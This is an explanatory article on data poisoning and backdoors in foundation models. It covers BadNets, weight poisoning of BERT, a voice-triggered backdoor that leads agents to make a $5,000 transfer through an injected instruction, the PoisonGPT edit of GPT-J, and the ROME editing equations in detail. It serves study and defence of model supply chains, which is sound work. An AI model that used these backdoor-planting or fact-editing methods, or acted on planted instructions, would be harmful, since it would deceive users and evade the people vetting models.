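# Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks on Foundation Models, with the PoisonGPT Case

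## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and how do they differ?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger, and stays hidden otherwise. The terms often appear together because poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor. But poisoning is a method and a backdoor is a result, and either can occur without the other.

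Data poisoning and backdoors both matter a good deal for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and other people adapt to many uses. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a weakness in such a model can affect many different applications built on it.

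### How a language model comes about

A large language model (LLM) works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are often billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Much of the difficulty of this subject arises because nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

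*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) divides a large language model's life into four stages: collecting and cleaning data, pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment, and deployment. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. There is too much of this text for anyone to read through. Even the fairly small model of 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) was pretrained on 260 billion tokens. Post-training covers the later training stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on people's choices between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In deployment, the weights normally stay fixed and users send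 inputs. *On the Privacy of LLMs* places the planting of a backdoor in pretraining or fine-tuning and its activation in deployment, so a long time may pass between the two.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People share these on model hubs such as Hugging Face, where users can also upload altered copies of other people's models. A company that builds on such a model depends on strangers for both the text the model learned from and the file of weights.

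### The way in and the result

In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates only the training examples, and the victim produces the compromised model by training on them. Researchers report either the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) or their share of the training data (the poisoning rate). In weight tampering, the attacker changes a trained model's parameters directly and passes on the altered file, so the original training data can be clean.

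Some papers call weight tampering "model poisoning" or "weight poisoning". Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) use "weight poisoning" in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, where they altered copies of a downloadable language model by training it further on examples they chose. This is weight tampering, though it may look like data poisoning, because the victim receives a file of weights and never handles the examples.

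A planted behaviour may appear all the time, whenever one topic comes up, or only when a trigger is present. Only the last kind is a backdoor. Each method of planting the behaviour can produce any of the three.

| | No trigger: the behaviour appears always, or whenever one topic comes up | Trigger: the behaviour appears only when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker changed the training data** | Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016 that kept learning from Twitter users. They corrupted it in less than a day (Vassilev and colleagues) | A model that writes gibberish after a trigger string, because its pretraining data held 250 poisoned documents (Souly and colleagues) |
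| **Attacker changed the weights** | PoisonGPT, a demonstration of July 2023 that altered one fact in the open-weight model GPT-J-6B | A sentiment classifier that rates any sentence as positive if it contains a certain rare string of letters (Kurita and colleagues) |

The rows matter for defence because a developer who inspects every training document is still not protected against a tampered weights file downloaded from a hub. The columns matter for testing because someone who asks a model ordinary questions has a fair chance of finding a behaviour that needs no trigger, but is very unlikely to enter a secret trigger string.

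### The attacker's goal in exact terms

Write f for a clean model and g for the tampered one. Let x be a clean input, meaning one without the trigger, and τ(x) the same input with the trigger added. The attacker wants two things at once:

- g(x) ≈ f(x) for clean inputs x;
- g(τ(x)) shows the target behaviour for nearly every x.

The target behaviour, or payload, is what the attacker wants the model to do once triggered. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, it is usually one wrong label. For a language model, it can range from a false claim to a page of nonsense.

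*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) states the conditions in terms closer to what a customer can check. The customer holds back some test data D and accepts a model if its accuracy on D reaches a threshold a*, so the attacker needs only A(g, D) ≥ a*, where A is accuracy. This is much weaker than requiring the backdoored model g to match the clean model f everywhere, since g may differ from f on any input the customer didn't test. The other condition is also loose, because it requires only that g give a different label from f on every input with the trigger, so a model that simply mislabels those inputs would qualify. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) requires that the model give such inputs one chosen label with high probability (for example, above 90%).

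Three metrics measure an attack's success. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy measures behaviour on clean inputs, but the term has two senses. In work on classifiers, it means accuracy at the task. Souly and colleagues trained some models to switch from English to German at a trigger, and for these they define it as the share of clean prompts on which the model does not switch. A model could score 100% on this measure and still have become worse at everything else. Near-trigger accuracy, also from their paper, is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

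Suppose an attacker has poisoned an English-language assistant so that a made-up word in the prompt makes it answer in German. A tester runs 200 prompts in three versions: unchanged, with the made-up word, and with a lookalike word one letter off. In this invented example, the assistant answers in German to 2 of the unchanged prompts, 184 of those with the made-up word, and 30 of those with the lookalike.

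- Clean accuracy is 198/200, or 99%.
- Attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%.
- Near-trigger accuracy is 170/200, or 85%.

This backdoor works, but it also fires on 15% of the lookalikes, so a user's typing error could expose it. The tester should also run the triggered prompts through an untampered model. If the made-up word looks German, that model might answer in German 60 times out of 200, and the tampering would then account for about 62 percentage points of the 92. Real experiments need the same control. Kurita and colleagues inserted their triggers into negative sentences and found that an untampered classifier called 4.2% of them positive anyway. They also excluded sentences that were already positive. Including these would have given even a model with no backdoor a high "success" rate.

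### Where the idea came from

Poisoning attacks predate the rise of deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the next ones to 2008, against spam filters. Those attacks reduced the victim's general performance, so an ordinary accuracy check would reveal them, whereas backdoors evade that check. The experiments that established backdoors date from 2017 to 2020 and used models far smaller than today's. Their figures are outdated, but the definitions still in use come from them.

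Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to each copy, gives the copies a false label, and trains the network as usual. With handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in a corner was enough to serve as the trigger. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the digits with the trigger.

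They then tried the attack on photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

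The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious.

In the last experiment, the customer retrained the American network on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Multiplying weights by hand is weight tampering, so the paper that launched the field had already combined weight tampering with data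 poisoning.

A few months later, Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model or the other training data and can only add a few examples to the training set. They attacked a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, aiming to have anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses recognized as one chosen person. With 57 poisoned images, roughly 0.01% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also measured how often the attack worked with a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, and held that this rate should be zero. Near-trigger accuracy is a later version of the same check. They explicitly treated poisoning as only one way to plant a backdoor. An insider could instead change the model's parameters directly, but poisoning requires less access.

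Kurita and colleagues extended backdoor attacks to language models that people download and fine-tune for themselves, using BERT, a standard model of the time. The victim's fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor, a problem that the dishonest trainer does not face. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change the weights. If the gradients for the victim's task and for the backdoor point in opposite directions, every step of fine-tuning damages the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such conflicts when they prepared the weights. They also replaced the internal representations of the trigger strings with the average of those for ten words that the model already associated with the target class, so that the triggers were linked to that class from the start.

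On a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, the full method flipped 100% of negative sentences to positive after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy of 92.3% against 92.9% for an untampered model. The penalty helped when the attacker had to guess at the victim's data. When the attacker used a different collection of film reviews as a stand-in, simple training on poisoned examples flipped only 14.5% of negative sentences and lowered clean accuracy to 83.1%. With the penalty, the figures were 99.8% and 92.7%. These results come from a classifier with two possible outputs, so they don't show how well a planted behaviour would persist in a model that writes free text and goes through much longer post-training.

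### NIST's definitions and the researchers'

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning in their glossary as any interference with a model during training. It can be data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, or model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters. They also classify poisoning by its result. Availability poisoning degrades the model overall, targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning produces a chosen behaviour on inputs that follow a particular pattern. They add that model poisoning can lead to targeted or backdoor attacks, so their scheme contains both dimensions of the table above under other names.

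Research papers often distinguish the dimensions less carefully. Souly and colleagues call backdoor poisoning attacks "a subclass of data poisoning attacks", which is accurate as written because the phrase covers only backdoors introduced through data. But a reader who overlooks the word "poisoning" may conclude that every backdoor is a case of data poisoning. The tampered BERT would then have no backdoor, although it meets both formal conditions. Gu and colleagues had already ruled out this conclusion by allowing their attacker to set the network's parameters by hand.

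The NIST text is also inconsistent in places. One glossary entry describes model poisoning as modifying the training process and another describes it as working through control of the model, while the main text describes it as directly modifying a trained model. The pages on generative AI are more confusing. They give a planted word that unlocks forbidden answers as an example of backdoor poisoning, but a planted word that spoils the model's summaries as an example of targeted poisoning. Both words are triggers, so it is hard to see why only the first counts as a backdoor.

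### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred web pages with the wrong date for a battle. A developer's crawler collects them, and the resulting model gives the wrong date to anyone who asks. This is what NIST calls targeted data poisoning. Most people would not call it a backdoor, because the wrong answer doesn't depend on a secret trigger. If an honest historian had made the same mistake on the same pages, the model would have come out the same. Whether the model is poisoned therefore depends on the intention of whoever wrote the pages, which nobody can determine by inspecting the weights.

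The other difficulty is that the formal definition of a backdoor also covers this false fact about the battle. If the trigger is "asks about the battle", the model matches a clean one on every other input and shows the target behaviour on this one, so it has a backdoor. Excluding false facts requires a further condition, and a reasonable candidate is that the trigger can be detached from the request. A secret string meets this condition because it can be added to a prompt about anything and change the answer to an unrelated question, whereas a question about the battle's date has to refer to the battle.

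By this test, an ordinary topic can be a trigger. A model that writes insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain country has a backdoor, even though users who mention the country don't know they are triggering it. Some cases are ambiguous, such as a model that writes effusively whenever one politician's name comes up. In these cases, the label probably matters less than a clear statement of which inputs count as clean.

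In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) use a person's voice as a natural trigger. They fine-tuned speech-transcription models to output a fixed phrase for recordings of the actor Judi Dench and to transcribe other people's speech normally. With OpenAI's model Whisper, real recordings of Dench that were not used in training triggered the phrase 90.2% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely across three training runs. Clips from other speakers triggered it 1.7% of the time. The model also became less accurate on ordinary speech, with the share of wrongly transcribed words on one benchmark rising from 6.7% to 13.2%.

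This is a backdoor under every definition above, but it does not fit NIST's general description of backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. Here the attacker needs no access once the model is in use, because the victim supplies the trigger by talking. In their glossary, they also require a trigger to be rare in normal operation, but this one is present in every sentence the victim says.

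Prompt injection is neither data poisoning nor a backdoor, because it changes neither the training data nor the weights. In the indirect form, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read during a task, such as a web page, and the model follows it. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The hidden text may look like a backdoor trigger, but giving the same input to a clean copy of the model can distinguish the two. If the clean copy also misbehaves, the fault lies in how such models treat their input, whereas if only the suspect model does, someone has probably tampered with it. The same test separates backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that fool a clean classifier.

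One attack can nevertheless combine a backdoor with a prompt injection. In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained a speech model to insert an instruction to make a $5,000 bank transfer into the target speaker's transcripts. They passed the transcripts to ordinary language-model agents in a sandbox, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Only the speech model had a backdoor. The agents received what was in effect a prompt injection, so a search of their weights would have found nothing.

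## What did PoisonGPT do, and what did it show?

PoisonGPT was a copy of an open-weight language model, altered to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Mithril Security, a startup that builds privacy and security tools for AI, put it on the model hub Hugging Face in July 2023 to show how easily a tampered model could pass for the original. Mithril had a fair point about downloaded models, but it had weak evidence for its claim that standard benchmarks could not detect the change.

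### The edit and the upload

*PoisonGPT*, the blog post that announced the demonstration, describes how Huynh and Hardouin downloaded GPT-J-6B, a model with about six billion parameters from the open-source research lab EleutherAI. They edited it with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that alters a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact. They gave ROME a subject, "first man who landed on the moon", and a new ending for a sentence about it, "Yuri Gagarin". They then uploaded the edited model under the account name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

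They then imagine a school that wants a chatbot to teach history and downloads the model from the wrong account. A student asks who first set foot on the moon and gets the false answer, while another question gets a correct one. The student's question is worded differently from the edited phrase, so the edit carried over to at least one paraphrase.

Huynh and Hardouin did not report how many other phrasings produced Gagarin, or whether the model still correctly answered related questions, such as who first orbited the Earth. They write that the model operates accurately on every prompt except the target one, but their evidence, a couple of sample questions and one benchmark, cannot establish that.

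### What happened on Hugging Face

The model's page on Hugging Face was less deceptive than the post's full title, which says that Mithril "hid" the model. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. It did not mention the false answer, so anyone who read it would have known that the model did not come from EleutherAI, but not that someone had tampered with it.

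Vice also reported more than 40 downloads, without giving a source for the figure. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told the reporter that the people who downloaded the model probably knew what it was and wanted to study it. His guess is plausible because the blog post directed curious readers to the model. Neither Mithril nor Vice identified anyone who had mistaken it for the original, so the download count doesn't show how many people were deceived.

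Hugging Face disabled the repository only after Mithril had publicly said what it contained, so the takedown doesn't show that the hub could have found the edit by itself. Huynh told Vice that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face several times beforehand but had not mentioned the planned upload. In retrospect, he said, more coordination would have been useful "to properly market our findings". Mithril kept a copy under its own name, which was still listed on its Hugging Face page in September 2025.

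### The ToxiGen test

Mithril's main evidence that the edit was hard to detect is a single comparison. Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. They argue that if the original had passed a safety threshold on this test, the edited model would have passed too.

The original and edited models scored nearly the same on ToxiGen, but ToxiGen is a test of toxic language. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half benign. Almost all avoid slurs and swearwords, so a classifier can't simply look for bad words. In the test software that Mithril used, the task is to label each text as hateful or not. Whether a model names Armstrong or Gagarin makes no difference to that task, so we should expect near-equal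 scores even if the edit were very easy to detect by other means.

The comparison provides some evidence that the edit did not badly damage the model overall, but this is hard to judge because Huynh and Hardouin report only the difference between the two accuracies. On the full dataset, a model that guessed at random would be right about half the time. Hartvigsen and colleagues also had people check 792 of the statements, who rated 30.2% of them harmful and 4% ambiguous. A model that labelled everything "not hateful" would be right on about two thirds of that set. If GPT-J-6B did little better than this before the edit, the edit could have done a good deal of damage without lowering the score. The size of the difference is not very informative either, because on a set of 792 statements one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, enough to account for the reported 0.1% difference.

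The obvious alternative is a test of factual knowledge. Suppose such a test has 1,000 questions, including one about who first walked on the moon, and the edited model answers only that question differently from the original. Its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, the same difference that Mithril found on ToxiGen. A customer who looked only at the totals would probably dismiss it as noise. A customer who compared the two models' answers question by question would find the edit immediately, but only if the test included a question about the moon landing.

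Benchmark totals may well be a poor way to find one false fact, as Huynh and Hardouin argue, but their experiment doesn't test this. Mithril checked only text unrelated to the edit, like a customer in Gu and colleagues' scenario who tests the wrong inputs. Huynh and Hardouin recognise part of the difficulty when they write that people would constantly have to think of new benchmarks to catch malicious behaviour.

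### Poisoning, backdoor or neither?

PoisonGPT was weight tampering rather than data poisoning, because Mithril changed the model's weights without adding or altering any training examples. It also had no backdoor in the sense that requires a trigger separate from the request, such as a secret string, because asking about the first man on the moon was enough to produce the false answer.

People still file the case under poisoning partly because of its name and partly because official catalogues use the word broadly. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, includes PoisonGPT as a case study in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In the July 2026 version, MITRE assigns Mithril's edit to a technique called "Poison AI Model", which covers changing weights directly as well as training on poisoned data. It does not assign the edit to the separate entry for "Training Data Poisoning". This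 agrees with the classification given here, but a reader who sees only the word "poison" could easily assume that Mithril had tampered with training data.

MITRE labels the case an "Exercise" and uses "Incident" for other cases, such as malware that unknown attackers hid in model files on Hugging Face. Not every source keeps this distinction. A MITRE news release introduced PoisonGPT as one of several case studies drawn from "incidents" of 2023. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, also includes Vice's article on the demonstration alongside reports of cases with real victims.

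The description of PoisonGPT as a "backdoor" comes partly from Mithril. Huynh told Vice that the people downloading the model were "aware of the backdoor". A year later, Millet's post *AICert v1.0* on the company's blog described Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper as building on Mithril's findings. The models in that paper behave normally at first and switch to unwanted behaviour later. Both cases involve a hidden change to a model, but PoisonGPT had no such switch, so evidence about one doesn't apply to the other. In particular, Mithril did no further training on the edited model, so its demonstration doesn't show whether the false fact would have survived fine-tuning.

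### Was it a realistic attack?

The impersonation is the easiest part to criticise, because it depended on a typing error. Huynh and Hardouin concede in the post that such a fake isn't difficult to defend against, and they note that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. Huynh told Vice it was "highly unlikely" that people would drop the "h" by chance and use the model unknowingly.

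Attackers have better options than waiting for a typing error, however, as two other exercises in MITRE's catalogue from later in 2023 show. In August a security researcher known as threlfall_hax created Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real organisations. Employees of those organisations took the accounts for official ones and asked to join, which gave the researcher full access to any models the employees uploaded, including the ability to replace them with malicious versions. In September researchers at the security company Trend Micro reported more than 8,000 private stores of software packages that their owners had left exposed on the internet. About 70% of the stores allowed outsiders to write to them, and the stores held over 1,000 AI models. An attacker could change a model there and keep its correct name, so users could download it without mistyping anything. The objection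 is sound for Mithril's own upload, but it gives little reason to discount the general risk.

A second criticism is that the edit involved nothing new. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to repeat a falsehood, and Kurita and colleagues had shown in 2020 that an attacker could pass on tampered weights containing a real trigger. ROME dates from 2022, and Mithril used it as published. This counts against PoisonGPT as research, but it doesn't make the threat any smaller, since attackers can use any of these methods.

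ROME may be more precise than fine-tuning and so leave fewer signs of tampering, but Huynh and Hardouin did not fine-tune a second copy to compare, so their demonstration provides no evidence for this. They did show that an attacker can plant a falsehood with only a public model, a public method and a one-line description of the new fact, and they published a notebook so that others could repeat the edit.

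### How much harm can one false fact do?

Huynh told Vice that PoisonGPT's consequences were minor because GPT-J-6B was "not very powerful" and the edit affected only its answers about the moon landing. GPT-J-6B is a base model, meaning it has had pretraining but no post-training, and few schools would have given it to students even in 2023. It is also much less capable than the open-weight models people download now.

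Mithril planted a falsehood that nearly every reader would recognise as wrong, which suited a demonstration but would make a real attack easy to notice. A false drug dose or a false claim about a little-known politician would be harder to notice and could do more damage. Language models also make factual mistakes without any tampering, so a user who did notice a planted falsehood would probably take it for an ordinary error.

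Huynh and Hardouin warn of much larger dangers, such as a state funding a model good enough to top Hugging Face's leaderboard, then using it to spread misinformation around the world or insert backdoors into the code it writes for programmers. Mithril edited only one fact, which is little evidence that such attacks would work. Stronger evidence would require planting many falsehoods at once, or a behaviour more complicated than a wrong name, and then showing that the model still worked well.

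### The commercial motive

Vice called PoisonGPT a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". Mithril's post invites readers, near the beginning and again at the end, to join a waiting list for AICert, a product the company was building to prove where a model came from. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement. But she agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue, and that current methods of examining models could miss important aspects of their behaviour.

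Tousignant also said that what Mithril had really shown was how little users know about training data, and that developers should document this data openly and link it verifiably to the model. Documenting the data would not have helped, because Mithril changed the weights after training, and even a complete and accurate list of GPT-J-6B's training data would have contained no trace of the edit. Only a verifiable link between the data and a particular file of weights addresses what Mithril did.

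The edit worked regardless of the commercial motive, and anyone with the published notebook could check this. But the motive may explain why the post moves so quickly from a copy with a misspelled name to the claim that nobody can know how a model was trained, which is a different problem. A user could have caught PoisonGPT without knowing anything about GPT-J-6B's training, by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) with the hash of EleutherAI's own copy. AICert is meant for the harder case, in which the user has no trusted original to compare with or does not trust the publisher.

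### What became of AICert

Mithril created the public code repository for AICert on 4 July 2023, the same month as the demonstration. It announced version 1.0 a year later, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains how the tool works. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. When the machine starts, the module records hashes of the machine's basic software so that later changes to it can be detected. After training, it binds the hashes of the code and data to the hash of the resulting weights in a certificate that outsiders cannot forge. Weights later edited with ROME would no longer match the certificate.

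Aguirre and Millet write that AICert could certify only fine-tuning, not training from scratch, that it needed publicly available data and rented machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that no third party had audited it. Even if AICert had existed in July 2023, neither the fake GPT-J-6B nor the real one would have had a certificate, so users could not have used certificates to tell them apart.

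Mithril Security also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. In describing the project, it writes that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors. Near the end, it acknowledges that the project had yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets. The second claim is accurate. If a developer fine-tunes a model on poisoned data, AICert will correctly certify that the model came from that data, but someone still has to examine the data and recognise the poison. Mithril Security concedes this in the documentation, where it calls the tool "not a silver bullet" and leaves users to judge whether the code and data are trustworthy.

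There is little public sign that many people adopted Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023). In May 2025 its GitHub repository had 15 stars, which users give to show interest, and two copies made by other developers. Mithril had last changed the code on 25 June 2024, about a month before the article with the Future of Life Institute appeared. These figures are only a rough guide, because companies could have used the tool without leaving a trace on GitHub. The product page was still online in February 2026, and on it Mithril still described proving where a model's weights came from as an unsolved problem.

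## How can one false fact be written into a model's weights?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method behind PoisonGPT, alters one matrix in a language model so that a chosen phrase leads to a new answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a theory about where models store facts. Later evidence has supported the method more than the theory, although an edited model's other answers often don't reflect what the new fact implies.

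### Causal tracing

A model such as GPT-J converts each token of a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and a feed-forward network, to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network processes each token separately. The model then predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state at the final layer.

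Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model predicts "Seattle". To find out which hidden states matter for such a prediction, Meng and colleagues ran the model in three ways:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
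- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved hidden state back in its place, then let the computation continue.

If o is the correct answer, the importance of the restored state is P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o), the probability that it wins back.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. The importance of this token was a new finding. Hidden states just before the prediction also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because they directly precede the model's output.

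Next they restored either the feed-forward outputs or the attention outputs over ten neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. When they held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values, restoring hidden states in the lowest layers no longer helped. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not have this effect. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

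Some cases differ from the averages. For example, in "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered for naming the manufacturer was "Windows". GPT-J's traces were broadly similar to GPT-2 XL's, but attention played a larger role in the first layers.

### A matrix as a memory

Each feed-forward network has two matrices. The network multiplies the hidden state by the first and applies a simple non-linear function to get a long vector k, which Meng and colleagues call the key. It then multiplies k by the second matrix, W, to get v = Wk, which they call the value, and the layer adds v to the hidden state. In their theory, the key at the end of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model has learned about it, including the city.

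All facts in W share the same numbers, so a change made for one key can alter the output for others, and the editor has to keep those side effects small. Let the columns of K be the keys the model uses and the columns of V the values it should return. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the matrix with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖². This is an idealisation, because real training adjusts W to predict text and involves no table of keys and values.

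They then look for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible while returning exactly the desired value for one key, Ŵk* = v*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the new one.
- k* is the key for the subject, and v* is the value that leads to the false answer.
- C = KKᵀ summarises which directions the model's keys usually point in, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
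- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is a column vector. Its numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W returns now. Its denominator is a single number that scales the change so that it closes the gap exactly.

The best-fit matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement Ŵk* = v* with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update.

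V cancels out in the subtraction, so the editor needs neither the model's training data nor a list of the facts to preserve. The only quantity that requires outside data is C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, called a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

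### Choosing the key and the value

To find k*, the editor runs the subject through the model and records the key at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. The words before the subject affect this key, so Meng and colleagues put various short random texts in front of the subject and averaged the resulting keys. When they skipped this step on GPT-2 XL, their overall test score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

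No formula gives v*, so the editor has to search for it. Let z be a candidate vector that replaces the feed-forward output at the subject's last token. With all weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts z to reduce

L(z) = −log P_z(o* | p) + D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′)).

o* is the false answer, p is the prompt that should lead to it, and p′ is the text "[subject] is a". P_z gives the model's probabilities with z in place, and P gives its original ones. The first term, which Meng and colleagues average over the random opening texts, shrinks as the false answer becomes more likely. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities after p′ move from the original ones. It penalises any z that changes what kind of thing the subject is, so that a tower moved to another city remains a tower. The best z becomes v*, and the formula above writes it into W.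 A whole edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

For PoisonGPT, Huynh and Hardouin put the subject "first man who landed on the moon" into the template "The {} was" to make the prompt p, and they chose "Yuri Gagarin" as the new completion o*. The key k* is taken at the subject's last token, "moon". The vector v* makes the model continue p with o*. The model should complete a second prompt p′, "first man who landed on the moon is a", much as it did before. By default, ROME writes the change into layer 6 of GPT-J's 28.

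The edit presumably carried over to the student's question in Mithril's story because the key at "moon" in that question is similar to k*. Similar keys also cause much of the unintended damage.

### A worked example

In a tiny example memory, each key and value has two numbers. W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The editor wants W to return v* = (0, 1) for the key k* = (1, 0).

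The old matrix returns (1, 0) for this key, so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Since C is the identity, C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, which makes Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives the new matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
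| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an overlapping key | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works and leaves the unrelated key alone, but it moves the overlapping one. In general, the output for any key k moves by r(k) × (v* − Wk*), where

r(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

r(k) is the share of the edit that leaks onto k. It is 1 for the edited key, 0 for (0, 1) and 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8). The formula is the same whether the overlapping key belongs to a paraphrase of the edited fact, where the editor wants the leak, or to a different fact, where the leak does damage.

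C can reduce the damage but may also move it to other keys. Suppose K contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) three times, because the model uses that key more often. C then has rows (2.08, 1.44) and (1.44, 2.92), and C⁻¹k* is (0.73, −0.36). The leak onto (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.6 to about 0.21. But the leak onto (0, 1) goes from 0 to about −0.49, which moves that key's output from (0, 1) to about (0.49, 0.51). Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which makes such collisions much easier to avoid, but the update still protects common keys better than rare ones.

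### Results on GPT-J

Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. They used 2,000 of them on GPT-J, one at a time, and computed three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts about the same subject.
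- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

| GPT-J | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
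| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

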